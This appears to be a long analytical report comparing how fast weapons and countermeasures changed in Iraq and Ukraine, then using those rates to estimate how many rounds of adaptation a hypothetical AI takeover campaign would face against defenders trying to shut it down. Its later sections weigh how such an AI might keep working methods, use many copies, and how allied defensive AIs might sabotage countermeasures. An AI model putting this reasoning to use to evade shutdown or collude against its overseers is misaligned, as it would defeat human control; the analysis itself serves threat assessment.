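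The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that each innovation in this war brings a shorter advantage than the one before. The two generations of Shahed fit this pattern. The propeller model remained a serious threat for more than three years, while the jet-powered model lost about half its advantage in five months. The fibre-optic drones used at the front are an exception, since they were still working well after 23 months.

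### A countermeasure from a satellite company

Russia also fitted some of its long-range drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. A pilot far away could watch the camera feed and steer in real time, as with an FPV drone at the front. Ukraine restricted this use of Starlink in February 2026, according to *How Ukraine is driving doctrinal change in modern warfare*.

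Ukraine could not have done so in the same way with its own jammers or guns. SpaceX controls which terminals may use its network, so it can withdraw access without anyone building or delivering equipment. Most of the delay in such a case comes from noticing the misuse, persuading the company to act and distinguishing enemy terminals from those of Ukrainian forces, who also depend on Starlink. There is no firm date for Russia's first use, so the total time this took cannot be calculated. There is also no separate interception rate for the drones that carried terminals, so their contribution to the rise from 80 to 90 percent that winter is unknown.

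Russian pilots were as skilled after the restriction as before, but they had lost the connection they needed to use that skill. An AI system that runs on rented computers could similarly lose access to those computers, and its ability to learn on the job would then help only if it had somewhere else to run.

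## How the cycle times compare across the cases

An Iraqi bomb-maker could change a bomb's radio frequency by replacing one component, while Russia needed a new engine, airframe and production line to make its long-range drones fly faster. The table compares the six contests. Most have more than one row because parts of the same weapon went out of date at very different speeds.

Confidence is high where documents from the time give firm dates. It is medium where the sources give rough dates or leave the effect in doubt, and low where the figure is an estimate not based on data or the cause is uncertain. An empty cell means no figure exists.

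| Contest | What changed | Time to counter | Time to replace | Kind of source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled bombs, Iraq | Trigger frequency | Weeks, probably more than six | Near zero | Journalism, an engineer's account | Medium |
| Radio-controlled bombs, Iraq | Radio triggers as a class | Three to four years | Near zero | Journalism, attack counts | Medium |
| Infrared triggers, Iraq | Trigger | At least 18 weeks | | Official inquiry | High for the minimum |
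| Bombs against armour, Iraq | EFPs used on the British Warrior | 16 months | At most 15 months | Official inquiry | Medium |
| Satellite-guided weapons, Ukraine | Excalibur shell | About 12 months | | Leaked assessments, press | Medium |
| Satellite-guided weapons, Ukraine | Gliding JDAM bomb | Weeks | Under three months | Leaked assessments, press | Medium |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine | Radio frequency | Six to eight weeks | About two weeks, in one case | Practitioners' estimates, press | Low |
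| Small attack drones, Ukraine | Fibre-optic cable | More than 23 months | | Journalism, think tanks | Medium |
| Long-range drones, Ukraine | Navigation antenna | Two to 11 months | About eight months | Think-tank study | Low |
| Long-range drones, Ukraine | Propeller drone | More than three and a half years | Two to four months | Ukrainian official counts | Medium |
| Long-range drones, Ukraine | Jet-powered drone | About five months from mass use | | Ukrainian official counts | Medium |

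Four cells are empty, for different reasons. The British documents give no date for the bombers' next trigger after infrared. Ukraine never got Excalibur working again. The other two cells are empty because Russia has not yet had to replace its cable or its jets.

In five of the seven rows with both figures, the attacker replaced the weapon faster than the defender had countered it. The likely exceptions are the JDAM and the antenna, where engineers had to redesign guidance equipment instead of taking something from stock. The formula at the start of this report implies that Russia had a working long-range drone more than 90 percent of the time as it moved from propellers to jets. For the antenna, the formula gives 20 to 58 percent. Both results are too low because the formula counts a countered weapon as useless.

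*From Shahed to Geran*, a history of the drone's parts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the antenna dates. The antenna combines several elements to cancel interference, and it can cancel one fewer source than it has elements. It therefore takes four jammers to defeat a four-element antenna and eight to defeat an eight-element one.

Russia gave the Geran a four-element antenna in mid-2023, and other Russian weapons had an eight-element one by March 2024. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77 percent that February to 97 percent in May. In what appears to be a Russian technical report, engineers blamed the design of the eight-element antenna, which placed two four-element units side by side instead of arranging all eight elements in a circle. Gerans had a circular version by January 2025. Ukraine took about 11 months to counter the antenna if Gerans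 still carried the four-element model in May 2024, or about two months if they had just received the eight-element one. CSIS could not establish which they carried.

It is also unclear how much the antenna mattered. Ukraine's General Staff reported that the country shot down only 71 percent of the drones from August to October 2024, before the earliest date for the circular version, so something else, perhaps a different way of counting, had already lowered the rate.

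### Settings, electronics and factories

The cases suggest that settings change in days or weeks, electronics in weeks or months, and vehicles and factories in months or years. The fastest reported changes were among Ukrainian drone units. Mick Ryan found in *Adaptation War* (2025), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, that these units often updated their software daily and changed their tactics every week or two.

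The Geran is a good check on the other comparisons because the same factories changed its different parts while facing the same enemy. After the circular antenna of January 2025, a 16-element version appeared by March and another layout about three months later. But the airframe stayed essentially Iranian until 2026. An Iranian jet-powered version had reached Ukraine in January 2024, but CSIS explains that Russia's own first jet kept the old airframe, which was too weak for the stresses of high speed. Mass launches of the jet version required a new airframe and began only in July 2026, 30 months after the Iranian jet reached Ukraine.

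Several cases do not fit, because changes of settings took months. StrategyPage reported that the Warlock's manufacturer could work out new frequencies in days, or weeks at most, but Army officials took months to approve them. Meduza reported that pilots of the Mavic, the Chinese camera drone, waited months for firmware that let them change frequency. The restriction on Starlink was also a change of settings. Ukrainian media reported a Geran with a Starlink terminal in September 2024, 17 months before Ukraine restricted this use.

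The Duke jammer, an electronic countermeasure, took about two and a half years to reach most of the force. The Pentagon's counter-IED organisation wanted technology that troops could use within two to eight months, which was "light speed" by Defense Department standards, according to Packet Storm's *Jamming Systems Play Secret Role In Iraq*.

Physical changes could be quick. British troops received their first Warriors with extra armour, and later their first Mastiffs, within six months of a formal request. Iraqi bombers went back to command wire and Russian crews in Kursk took up fibre-optic cable with almost no delay. In all these cases, someone had already developed the solution.

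The pattern therefore covers the time it takes to develop and make something new, but not the time officials take to approve it, which can be longer. A Ukrainian volunteer group invented a mobile drone-repair workshop in early 2023 and needed nine months to get it certified, even though the group had written the certification criteria itself. The group's chief executive gave this account in *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute.

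The pattern is also a poor guide to how long a weapon will stay effective, because a simple device can be hard to counter. A spool of glass fibre, for example, is simpler than a jet engine but has proved harder to counter.

### Why headline rates may mislead

The Strategist also reported that new battlefield technologies stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. It named no source for these figures and did not define what counted as a new technology. Its 2023 figure is about three times the eight weeks that Breaking Defense reported from the conference that year. If the decline from 2024 to early 2025 had continued at the same rate, new technologies would have lasted less than two weeks by early 2026, but the French armed forces staff still gave a figure of about six weeks in July 2026.

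One problem with such rates is that parts that change often produce the most news. Suppose a drone has ten parts, of which one changes every two weeks and the other nine change every two years. In a year, the fast part changes 26 times and the other nine change a total of 4.5 times. About 85 percent of the changes a reporter could write about therefore involve a part that lasts two weeks, although the average part lasts 94 weeks. A weapon that nobody has countered produces no story about a cycle.

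A careful CSIS study describes the Geran's development as a cycle of weeks, but the dates it gives put successive antennas two or three months apart. The study's best evidence for speed is a drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, one week after workers had installed its satellite receiver. That interval shows how quickly a finished drone reached the front, but not how quickly engineers could change the design.

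Many people who write about speed have a reason to stress it. Companies sell upgrades, and officers want money for them. Much of the American literature contrasts quick enemies with a slow Pentagon to argue for reform. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, reported that the makers of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, respond to operators' complaints "within weeks", but gave no dated example. The article's hit rate of 77.7 percent is a Russian claim. The case for reform may still be sound, and Ruzic qualifies it, noting that Ukraine's speed depends on wartime conditions that a country at peace could not reproduce.

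Counting from wide use instead of first use can change a figure by years. The jets took about five months to counter if the count starts with the mass launches of July 2026, but about 34 months under the strict definition, which starts with first use. In November 2023 someone taped a mobile-phone modem to the tail of a Geran, apparently to locate air defences. Almost all Gerans carried a standard version of the modem by June 2025, 19 months later.

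Fibre-optic drones spread unevenly as well. Ryan wrote in 2025 that they were still a small share of the drones in use. That autumn, more than a year after Kursk, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told ISW that the Russians there still flew mostly radio-controlled drones because they lacked operators trained on fibre-optic ones.

Those radio drones also kept working after their counter appeared. Similarly, an Iraqi trigger that American jammers could block in Baghdad might still work against a vehicle without the new threat load. Meduza makes a similar point about jamming, which can no longer defeat drones outright but still makes them much more expensive to build. When a report calls a weapon "obsolete" after six weeks, often only the best-equipped opponents can counter it.

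### Is Russia three to six months behind?

Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that Russian changes "consistently follow Ukrainian innovations by 3-6 months". The article has no named author and gives no cases or data for the figure. It also does not specify whether the interval ends when Russia first copies an innovation or when most of its units have it.

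The same article reports that Russia needed a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation in early 2023, and as little as two or three days by 2024 or 2025. These figures are compatible with the longer lag only if countering a device is much faster than copying it. The article contradicts itself on fibre-optic drones, saying in one place that Russia was responding to Ukraine's and in another that Russia moved first.

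RazomUA's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away* suggests, as a premise rather than a finding, that Russia can copy an organisational model in half a year. One pair of dates roughly fits this. Ukraine established its separate drone force by decree in February 2024, and Russia set up Rubicon, its centre for advanced drone units, at about the same time or later that year. The gap was ten months at most, but Rubicon may not have been a copy.

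The claim that Ukraine usually moves first is better supported than the number. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concludes that Ukraine typically leads in new technology while Russia copies it and expands production. New Kontinent's *Early in the War, Moscow Struggled to Shift Gears* gives a reason. Ukrainian units quickly introduce new methods but can struggle to spread them through the whole army. Russian commanders learn more slowly because subordinates are reluctant to report failure, but once commanders accept a lesson, they can spread it across the army and the arms industry.

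A single lag is therefore the wrong measure. Suppose Ukraine introduces a device in January and equips half its units by the following January. Russia copies it in June and equips half its own units by that November. Russia is then five months behind in first using the device but two months ahead in equipping half its units.

Russia has also led some contests from the start, as with fibre-optic cable. In the contest over long-range drones, Russia usually changed first and Ukraine had to respond.

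### Did faster learning make either army more effective?

Ryan separates tactical adaptation, which covers changes on the battlefield and the training that spreads them, from strategic adaptation, such as expanding arms production or building a national air defence system. This roughly matches the pattern above, in which units can change tactics within weeks but a country needs years to build an arms industry. His interviewees said that Russia changed its battlefield tactics every two to three months, several times more slowly than Ukrainian drone units did. But these are Ukrainian estimates of Russian behaviour, and the comparison is between a whole army and its opponent's most inventive units.

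Ryan asks whether this adaptation improved military effectiveness, the ability to turn people, money and equipment into fighting power. He concludes that Russia did well at the strategic level, by raising a larger army and expanding its industry, but could not turn this into comparable success on the battlefield. Russia held about 7 percent of Ukraine before the 2022 invasion and had taken another 12 percent by mid-2025, with casualties two to four times Ukraine's. He thinks Ukraine's adaptation improved its effectiveness more, above all at sea, where its drone boats helped it take control of the western Black Sea.

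The conclusion is plausible, but Ryan measures the two sides differently. He judges Russia mainly by the ground it took and Ukraine by its survival and its success at sea. Ukraine would have looked much worse if he had judged it by the ground it retook. Small territorial gains also don't show that an army failed to improve, because its opponent may have improved at the same rate, as in the Afghan bomb records. *Russia’s Changes in the Conduct of War Based on Lessons from Ukraine* is less dismissive and argues that Russian work on drones and electronic warfare clearly changed the battlefield.

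Clark and colleagues go further than Ryan and treat the speed of learning as a weapon. In what they call "adaptation in contact", engineers use data from the fighting to change software, tactics or equipment, and the changes reach the force before the enemy can respond. The advantage comes from changing the whole force between battles, not from deciding faster during one. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an episode of the electronic warfare podcast From the Crow's Nest, Clark added that an army could also mislead an opponent into working on the wrong countermeasures by showing it behaviour that the army would not use in combat.

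Clark and colleagues' main example is again the Black Sea, where small teams kept changing the hulls, payloads and software of Ukraine's drone boats and denied the Russian fleet the open water. The example is a good one because the effect was large and Ukraine had no comparable navy. But the war on land has not borne out their claim that a faster-adapting force can "decisively defeat" one with superior firepower. In the podcast, Clark attributed the stalemate partly to Russia learning to adapt as well. Learning speed may therefore decide a contest only while one side is clearly faster, and that lead can disappear.

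Clark and colleagues recommend several separate learning loops, each at a pace that suits its mission, so that the slowest-changing equipment does not hold back the rest. This makes sense if settings, electronics and factories change at different speeds. Their statement that equipment changes "over weeks rather than years" refers to electronic warfare, communications, flight profiles and payloads, most of which are among the things that change faster.

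Iraq shows that tactical success does not always bring strategic success. The Pentagon's counter-IED organisation set out to defeat roadside bombs "as weapons of strategic influence". According to War on the Rocks, this meant making them so costly and risky that insurgents would move on to something else. American engineers countered one trigger after another, but the insurgents kept using bombs.

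### Mass, manpower and basic skills

Other observers think the latest device matters less than the number of people and weapons available. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told *The Strategist* that "innovation is not the decisive factor" and that the real competition was to produce more. Bolton and Nagl, in *Innovation and Adaptation* (2026), described 2024 as a year of inconclusive counterattacks and minimal territorial gains, despite enormous losses and much new technology.

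The Russian advance into Pokrovsk in 2025 supports this view. It took 21 months and at least 170,000 troops, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*. Troop numbers alone had not been enough, however, and the Institute also credits attacks on Ukrainian supply lines, in which drones played a large part.

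Burke (2026) reported in *August in Ukraine* that analysts and senior officers still regarded drones as support for infantry and armoured vehicles. Many drones fail to explode or never reach the target, and darkness, bad weather and jamming limit their use. One Ukrainian officer said that "artillery works all the time". Another Ukrainian source told Burke that drones caused 97.8 percent of Russian battlefield casualties. Both accounts can be true, because even if drones kill most of a village's defenders, troops still have to occupy it.

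The best recent evidence for innovation is from February 2026, when Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days. CFR attributes this largely to expanded drone operations. Ukraine also restricted Russia's use of Starlink that month, which may have helped, and nobody has separated the two effects. CFR credits a greater number of drones rather than a new model, so its explanation also supports the importance of mass.

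Drones have not removed the need for skilled people. According to Meduza, each one still needs at least one operator, so drone units take up trained people whom both armies are short of elsewhere. Large specialised units also destroy more targets per drone than small teams within ordinary brigades, so two armies with the same drone can get very different results. The Atlantic Council recommends that Ukraine copy Rubicon's methods by training more people and sharing front-line experience more systematically.

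### What expired and what lasted

Frequencies and threat loads went out of date within weeks, and antennas within months. The Warlock jammers and the Excalibur shell lost most of their value within a few years of reaching the troops. One Ukrainian commander told Ryan that "what worked last year no longer works".

The supply networks behind these devices lasted much longer. According to the U.S. Army's *Rethinking IED Strategies*, Iraqi insurgents could order and stockpile parts through ordinary electronics shops, and explosives were plentiful. In the summer of 2005, British intelligence traced infrared sensors, EFPs and radio arming devices to designs from Hizballah and Iran's Quds Force, according to the Iraq Inquiry. A countermeasure to one of these did not cut off the source of the others. Similarly, Russia kept buying Chinese electronics for the Geran while the drone's antennas, modems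 and cameras changed.

Knowledge of electronics and good organisation also stayed useful longer than particular devices did. Ukraine's air defence command has a team of analysts who travel between command posts, study what happened in each attack and use the lessons to update software. The team can keep doing this when the type of drone changes, for example from propeller to jet engine.

Basic fieldcraft, such as digging in, dispersing and hiding, remained useful throughout. North Korean troops lacked some of it when they entered combat in Kursk in late 2024. They attacked in large groups with little support from artillery or drones, and Ukrainian forces killed or wounded many of them. SCSP reports that by February 2025 the North Koreans had changed their formations, coordinated better with artillery and learned to spot, avoid and destroy drones. They needed two or three months to learn skills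 that other soldiers in the war already had. By mid-2025 they had suffered around 4,000 casualties.

Some human skills did lose value. By late 2005, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Conclusions*, British troops were making all journeys by air or in convoys protected by armoured vehicles, so they had less use for their experience of patrolling in the Snatch. Some Russian units near Kharkiv had the opposite problem, because fibre-optic drones existed but too few people could fly them.

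How long a skill lasts also depends on how broadly one defines it. Knowing which frequency to use in Baghdad was useful for weeks, knowing how to build a radio trigger for three or four years, and knowing how to attack vehicles with roadside bombs for the whole war. Comparing "a frequency" with "knowledge of electronics" exaggerates the difference between devices and skills, since almost any broad category outlasts its parts. Some difference remains, though, because the engineers who wrote a new threat load did not have to relearn how radio works.

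## How often an AI campaign would need new skills at these rates

Nobody seems to have used the adaptation rates from Iraq or Ukraine to estimate how often an AI campaign would need new skills, so the estimates here are inferred from the wars. The nearest published argument is more general. It comes from *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the world, for having the leading AI rapidly gain enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were.

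### Rounds in a campaign

If an AI replaces each method as soon as defenders counter it, then for each capability:

rounds = length of campaign ÷ time to counter

If defenders need six weeks to respond, the French estimate for drones, a two-year campaign would go through about 17 countermeasure cycles. If they need 12 months, as Russia did with the Excalibur shell, it would go through two. At either rate, a two-week campaign would end before defenders had countered anything.

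| Length of campaign | Six weeks to counter | 18 weeks to counter | 12 months to counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Six months | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Two years | 17.3 | 5.8 | 2 |

The number of rounds depends heavily on which rate is right. The Strategist's unsourced figures for Ukraine, which fall from seven months per round to as little as four weeks, would give three to 26 rounds in two years.

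These are the rounds for a single capability. A campaign that relied on five capabilities, each lasting six weeks, would need about 87 replacements in two years. It could need more or fewer if the capabilities were related, since one countermeasure might defeat several, as one jammer blocked many kinds of trigger.

The formula gives an upper limit because it leaves out the time the AI spends without a working method. If each replacement takes six weeks, a full cycle takes 12 weeks, and about nine cycles fit into two years. If each replacement takes 12 weeks, a full cycle takes 18 weeks, and about six fit. A slower AI would need fewer new methods only because it would spend more of the campaign without a working one.

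### How much of the time a method works

The table uses the earlier formula, time to counter ÷ (time to counter + time to replace), and assumes that defenders always need six weeks to counter a capability. The last two columns are for a campaign with five capabilities that fail independently.

| Time to replace | One capability works | All five work at once | At least one of five works |
|---|---|---|---|
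| One week | 86% | 46% | Over 99.9% |
| Six weeks | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 12 weeks | 33% | 0.4% | 87% |

If a campaign can continue with any one of its methods, replacing the others slowly does little harm. The Iraqi bombers were close to this, because they could use command wire when jammers blocked their radios. If a campaign needs all its methods to work at once, it is stalled more than half the time even when replacing each one takes only a week.

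The length of the gaps matters too. Insurgents could stop bombing for a month and start again. An AI that people were trying to shut down might not survive 12 weeks without a working method, even if it had one often enough on average over two years. But a countered method might keep some of its effect, as the JDAM did.

### New information or a new skill

The argument about AI concerns skills, but not every round of countermeasures requires a new skill. Sometimes a side already knows how to do what is needed and lacks only a fact, such as which frequency is still open.

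One July, Russian drones in southern Donbas suddenly switched from 700–1,000 megahertz to 400–500, which Ukrainian jammers did not cover. According to *Fighting flight*, Ukraine lost tens of military vehicles a day, and the front there stabilised only weeks later, after its forces had worked out what was happening and obtained jammers for the new band. The switch required different radios but little or no new skill, because the Russian pilots could fly as before.

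Some equipment makes this kind of change by itself. GIS Reports describes Ukrainian control systems that diagnose jamming as it happens and switch channels automatically. The drone adapts without anyone rewriting its software during the flight. A model with frozen weights could similarly respond to new information if its training had prepared it to do so.

Building the first fibre-optic drone came closer to requiring a new skill, since someone had to work out how to make a small aircraft carry and unwind kilometres of fibre. But *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) points out that wire-guided munitions already existed, so the developers were applying a known technique to a new machine. Later changes could be much smaller. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes a technician in central Ukraine who had started putting the drone's electronics in the hollow core of the cable spool.

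Old methods can also become useful again. The Kyiv Independent reported that chaff, which developed from the foil strips that Allied aircraft dropped in the Second World War, was helping to protect long-range drones from Russian air defences. The calculation of 17 rounds assumes that countered methods never become useful again, so if some do, a campaign would need fewer new ones.

A stricter standard for a new skill comes from the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Its author imagines training a model on no linear algebra and then giving it the textbooks. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because each concept makes sense only to someone who already has several others. By that standard, probably no round in either war required a new skill. The developers who put fibre on a drone already understood drones and fibre, and the bombers around al-Amara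 could learn about infrared triggers from people who had used them.

The table sorts some of the rounds by what they required and converts the observed pace to a two-year campaign.

| What the round required | Examples | Observed pace | Rounds in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Radio frequencies in Iraq and Ukraine | One every six to eight weeks | 13 to 17 |
| A redesign with existing skills | Russian navigation antennas, mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Five in about two years | 5 |
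| A skill borrowed from others | EFPs, then infrared triggers, at al-Amara | One year apart | 2 |
| A new type of weapon | Fibre-optic drones, jet-powered Gerans | One per contest in about four years | Less than 1 |

A two-year campaign needs about 17 new skills if every round requires one. It needs two or three if only borrowed skills and new types of weapon count, and it may need none if only new types of weapon count.

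The sorting is a matter of judgement, and an antenna designer might object that going from four elements to 16 took real learning, which would move five rounds into a harder category. The table also records only what each side did, not what else it might have been forced to do. People usually try the easy changes first. Iraqi bombers kept changing frequency until the jammers covered most of the frequencies they could use, then gave up on radio. A longer campaign could therefore need new skills more often towards its end than the average suggests.

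### Selection among many groups

An insurgency can adapt without any of its members learning much. Suppose defenders introduce a countermeasure when each of 160 cells, the Pentagon official's minimum for Iraq, happens to be using a slightly different method. If each method has a 2 percent chance of still working, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^160, or 96 percent. The other cells can copy it, or the army captures them and the successful cell's methods make up a larger share of the remaining attacks, so the insurgency appears to an observer to have found an answer.

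Selection among groups cannot fully explain the bombers' speed. In Afghanistan, a smaller share of planted bombs exploded in winter, when the full-time fighters were away, which suggests that skilled people also mattered. But some of the adaptation measured in these wars probably came from selection, and a single group would have adapted more slowly.

An AI system could run as many copies, which seems to give it the same advantage. Experiments with programs show that selection can work without people. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 440*, described how the Japanese company Sakana used language models to evolve programs that fight each other in Core War, a programming game from the 1980s. The programs had to defeat a growing set of past opponents, so they kept changing as the opposition did. However, the game has exact rules and a program's failure has almost no consequences, and neither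 is true of a contest with people.

Selection also needs variety. Iraqi cells had different leaders, suppliers and favourite triggers. Copies of one model share weights, so they may tend to make the same choices and mistakes. If all 160 copies would choose the same method, the chance that one of them has a working answer falls back to 2 percent. Differences in their inputs and notes would raise that chance, but nobody knows by how much.

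Failed attempts can also help defenders. In Iraq, American engineers could study bombs that hadn't exploded. An insurgency whose cells didn't know each other could lose one without exposing the rest, but if one copy of an AI model failed, defenders could learn something that applied to every copy.

### Defenders who are not an army

The British and American armies knew they were under attack, roughly who was attacking them, and which weapon had done the damage. An AI campaign might leave all three unclear for some time.

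*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND. The participants played senior American officials responding to a massive cyberattack whose source the government was struggling to identify. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought existing capabilities would be insufficient, and participants indicated that the United States had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. They also noted that AI expertise was concentrated in private companies and that the government would depend on network owners to learn what the AI was doing.

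The script set the week, so the exercise does not measure how long attribution would take. The participants also had only two hours and no preparation. But the exercise shows a delay that hardly existed in Iraq, where the first infrared-triggered bomb became known when it exploded.

Even a modest delay in noticing a new method can add more time than engineering the countermeasure. If defenders need six months to recognise a method and six weeks to counter it, the full cycle takes 32 weeks, and a two-year campaign goes through only about three rounds. If AI tools cut the engineering to a single day, the cycle falls to 26 weeks and the campaign goes through four rounds.

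The Pentagon paid for a continuous series of upgrades, which few hospitals, banks or water companies could afford. Lack of warning might matter less than expected, since the British had predicted infrared triggers and troops still waited months for a countermeasure.

Defenders could have one advantage over an army, which often has to capture a weapon before it can study it. Defense.info reports that both sides in Ukraine encrypt their software to keep opponents from studying captured equipment. An AI's developer would normally have an exact copy of its weights. If the weights are frozen, defenders could test countermeasures on the copy as often as they liked, and the AI they faced would differ from the copy only in its notes. They would need the developer's cooperation, and the copy would have to behave the same way in tests as the AI does in the campaign.

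If the AI changed its own weights during the campaign, that copy would gradually go out of date, and the AI would be harder to repair. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that people can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but do not know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the model's weights. So frozen weights could help defenders even if the AI never ran out of methods.

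### Defenders with AI

Defenders might also respond much faster than the armies did. *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that forecasts of disaster from AI tend to assume that society won't adapt. Its main comparison is with early 2020, when the author expected Western countries to do too little about COVID, but most soon reacted strongly. It adds that poor computer security leaves room for cheap improvements, and that plentiful AI security expertise would also help defenders.

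The comparison shows that societies can act within weeks once a danger is obvious, but the essay gives no rate for AI. It also says that adaptation could fail if an AI's capabilities are secret, concentrated and sudden. People worry most about AI campaigns that meet those conditions, so the exception could cover many of the cases that matter here.

Some defences could be ready in advance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about designing safeguards for critical infrastructure against a future superintelligence. The time to counter would be zero for any method that such a safeguard already stopped.

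Suppose, though, that AI makes both sides ten times as fast. If countering a method and replacing it each took six weeks before, each now takes about four days. A working method is still available 50 percent of the time, because that share depends only on the ratio of the two intervals. But the maximum number of rounds in two years rises from 17 to 173, and 20 usable methods would last a frozen model 12 weeks instead of 120. If frozen weights do limit an AI, AI-assisted defence would therefore make that limit much tighter.

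People disagree about whether defenders could trust their AI. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of Buterin's essay, one critic replied that the defensive technology in the scenario would come from AIs, and that the best of these would be allied with each other. Those AIs could fail to produce a defence that threatened the takeover, or produce a poor version. Countermeasures could then take longer to arrive than in either war. The critic thought Buterin's picture required a world with many more independent AIs.

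Even a loyal AI defender has weaknesses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in a report that attackers can evade machine-learning defences by manipulating the patterns the systems rely on. Making the systems harder to deceive often makes them less accurate. The report predates today's models, but defenders would still have to test new countermeasures for side effects, as American engineers did with each new threat load.

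If both sides can obtain similar models, neither may stay ahead for long. Similarly, according to CNAS, drones had not given either army in Ukraine a decisive advantage, partly because much of the technology was commercial, so innovations spread quickly.

### Parts and factories

A force that learns quickly still needs parts to build its improved designs. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu (2026) attributes Ukraine's success with drones partly to rapid adaptation, but warns that production still relies heavily on Chinese components and materials, including sensors, motors and battery cells.

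A RUSI commentary recommends looking at how quickly each component of a drone changes instead of treating the drone as a single product. The time to replace a method depends on the slowest component that has to change. An AI that could design a new airframe in an afternoon would still need a factory to build it.

Defenders face the same limit when their countermeasure is physical, as Ukraine did when it needed interceptors fast enough to catch jets. Mick Ryan writes for the Lowy Institute that Russian crews adapted very quickly to Ukraine's earlier interceptors, partly by studying videos on social media, and that Russia's larger industry then helped spread the changes. The Australian Army Research Centre treats the ability to design, manufacture, field, adapt and counter drones as a single factor in effectiveness.

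Physical production would probably lengthen an AI campaign. If the AI needed new factories, defenders would have years to respond, and the AI would have to get through many more rounds of countermeasures. A campaign confined to computers could be shorter, but whoever controlled the computers might be able to end it.

### The case for a stall and the reply

Slashdot's *New Research Reveals AI Lacks Independent Learning, Poses No Existential Threat* (2024) gave an early version of the sceptical argument. It summarised a study that found large language models could not learn new skills without explicit instructions, and concluded that they were unlikely to pose an existential threat. The study covered much weaker models than today's, and its conclusion would not hold for a campaign that needed no new skills.

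A more careful sceptic can accept that most rounds require only information. Suppose that in each round a frozen model has a 90 percent chance of finding a replacement among the things it already knows how to do. Its chance of getting through 17 rounds without a failure is 0.9^17, or about 17 percent. Faster defenders would lower this further, as would a campaign that depended on several capabilities at once. Insurgents who lacked a skill could learn it or find someone to teach them, but a frozen model would still lack it next month. On this view, an AI that cannot learn on the job would probably stall in a long campaign, even though new skills are rarely needed.

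The best reply is that a campaign can survive one failed round of adaptation. Ukraine never got Excalibur working again, but it had other weapons and kept fighting. An attacker also doesn't need to be able to replace every method if one of them lasts. Of the 11 weapons and parts compared earlier, three lasted nearly two years or longer: radio triggers as a class, fibre-optic cable and the propeller-driven Shahed. The 11 are famous cases, not a random sample, so the true proportion is probably lower. Still, one such method could be enough for an AI's two-year campaign, and a short campaign might need no replacements.

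The 90 percent figure is also an assumption. One participant in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argued that AIs do not need to learn much on the job, because they have already learned so much in training. The comment was about AI research, but if it also holds for conflict, the chance of finding a replacement in each round could be much higher. At 99 percent per round, a frozen model would have an 84 percent chance of getting through 17 rounds. We can't tell from the wars which figure is more accurate, because the soldiers, engineers and insurgents who fought them could all learn between rounds.

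## How quickly AI systems can gain skills after training

Some drones in Ukraine carry small AI models with frozen weights. The models pick out or follow vehicles in the drone's camera feed, and software steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight. If Russian crews change how their trucks look, the model cannot learn the new look by itself, so someone has to retrain it and install the new version.

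### Steering without a radio link

The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target is in view, selects it on the screen and hands over control. Software on the drone then follows the target from one camera frame to the next and steers towards it. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych) describes this phase as the final several hundred metres. The drone no longer needs to receive commands or send video, so a jammer beside the target has no radio link to break. A fibre-optic cable removes the need for a radio link throughout the flight, but the drone has to carry the cable.

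How much the software helps against jamming depends partly on the range at which it can lock on to a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes portable Russian jammers that protect the area within 200 to 300 metres of them. Recognition software at first worked from only about 300 metres, so the drone was already at the edge of the jammed area before the software could help. The average lock-on range in combat later rose to about one kilometre. By the jamming formula given earlier, a jammer that reaches 300 metres would need about 11 times the power to reach one kilometre. Larger jammers can still cut the link before the pilot has found a target.

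CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for drones without this guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it, which is 3.5 to 8 times as high. But CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without it. If the new equipment went mostly to them, the software multiplied their success rate by only about 1.4 to 2.7. The figures come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the software, rather than from a count of flights. Part of the gain is also unrelated to jamming, because the software avoids pilots' mistakes and keeps working when a hill blocks the signal.

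Individual pilots do describe a large difference. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), one says of a strike on what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

AI-powered drones were rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), pilots still flew most drones by hand in June 2026. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October both armies were using AI-powered drones and that President Zelensky had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

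### Zebra stripes

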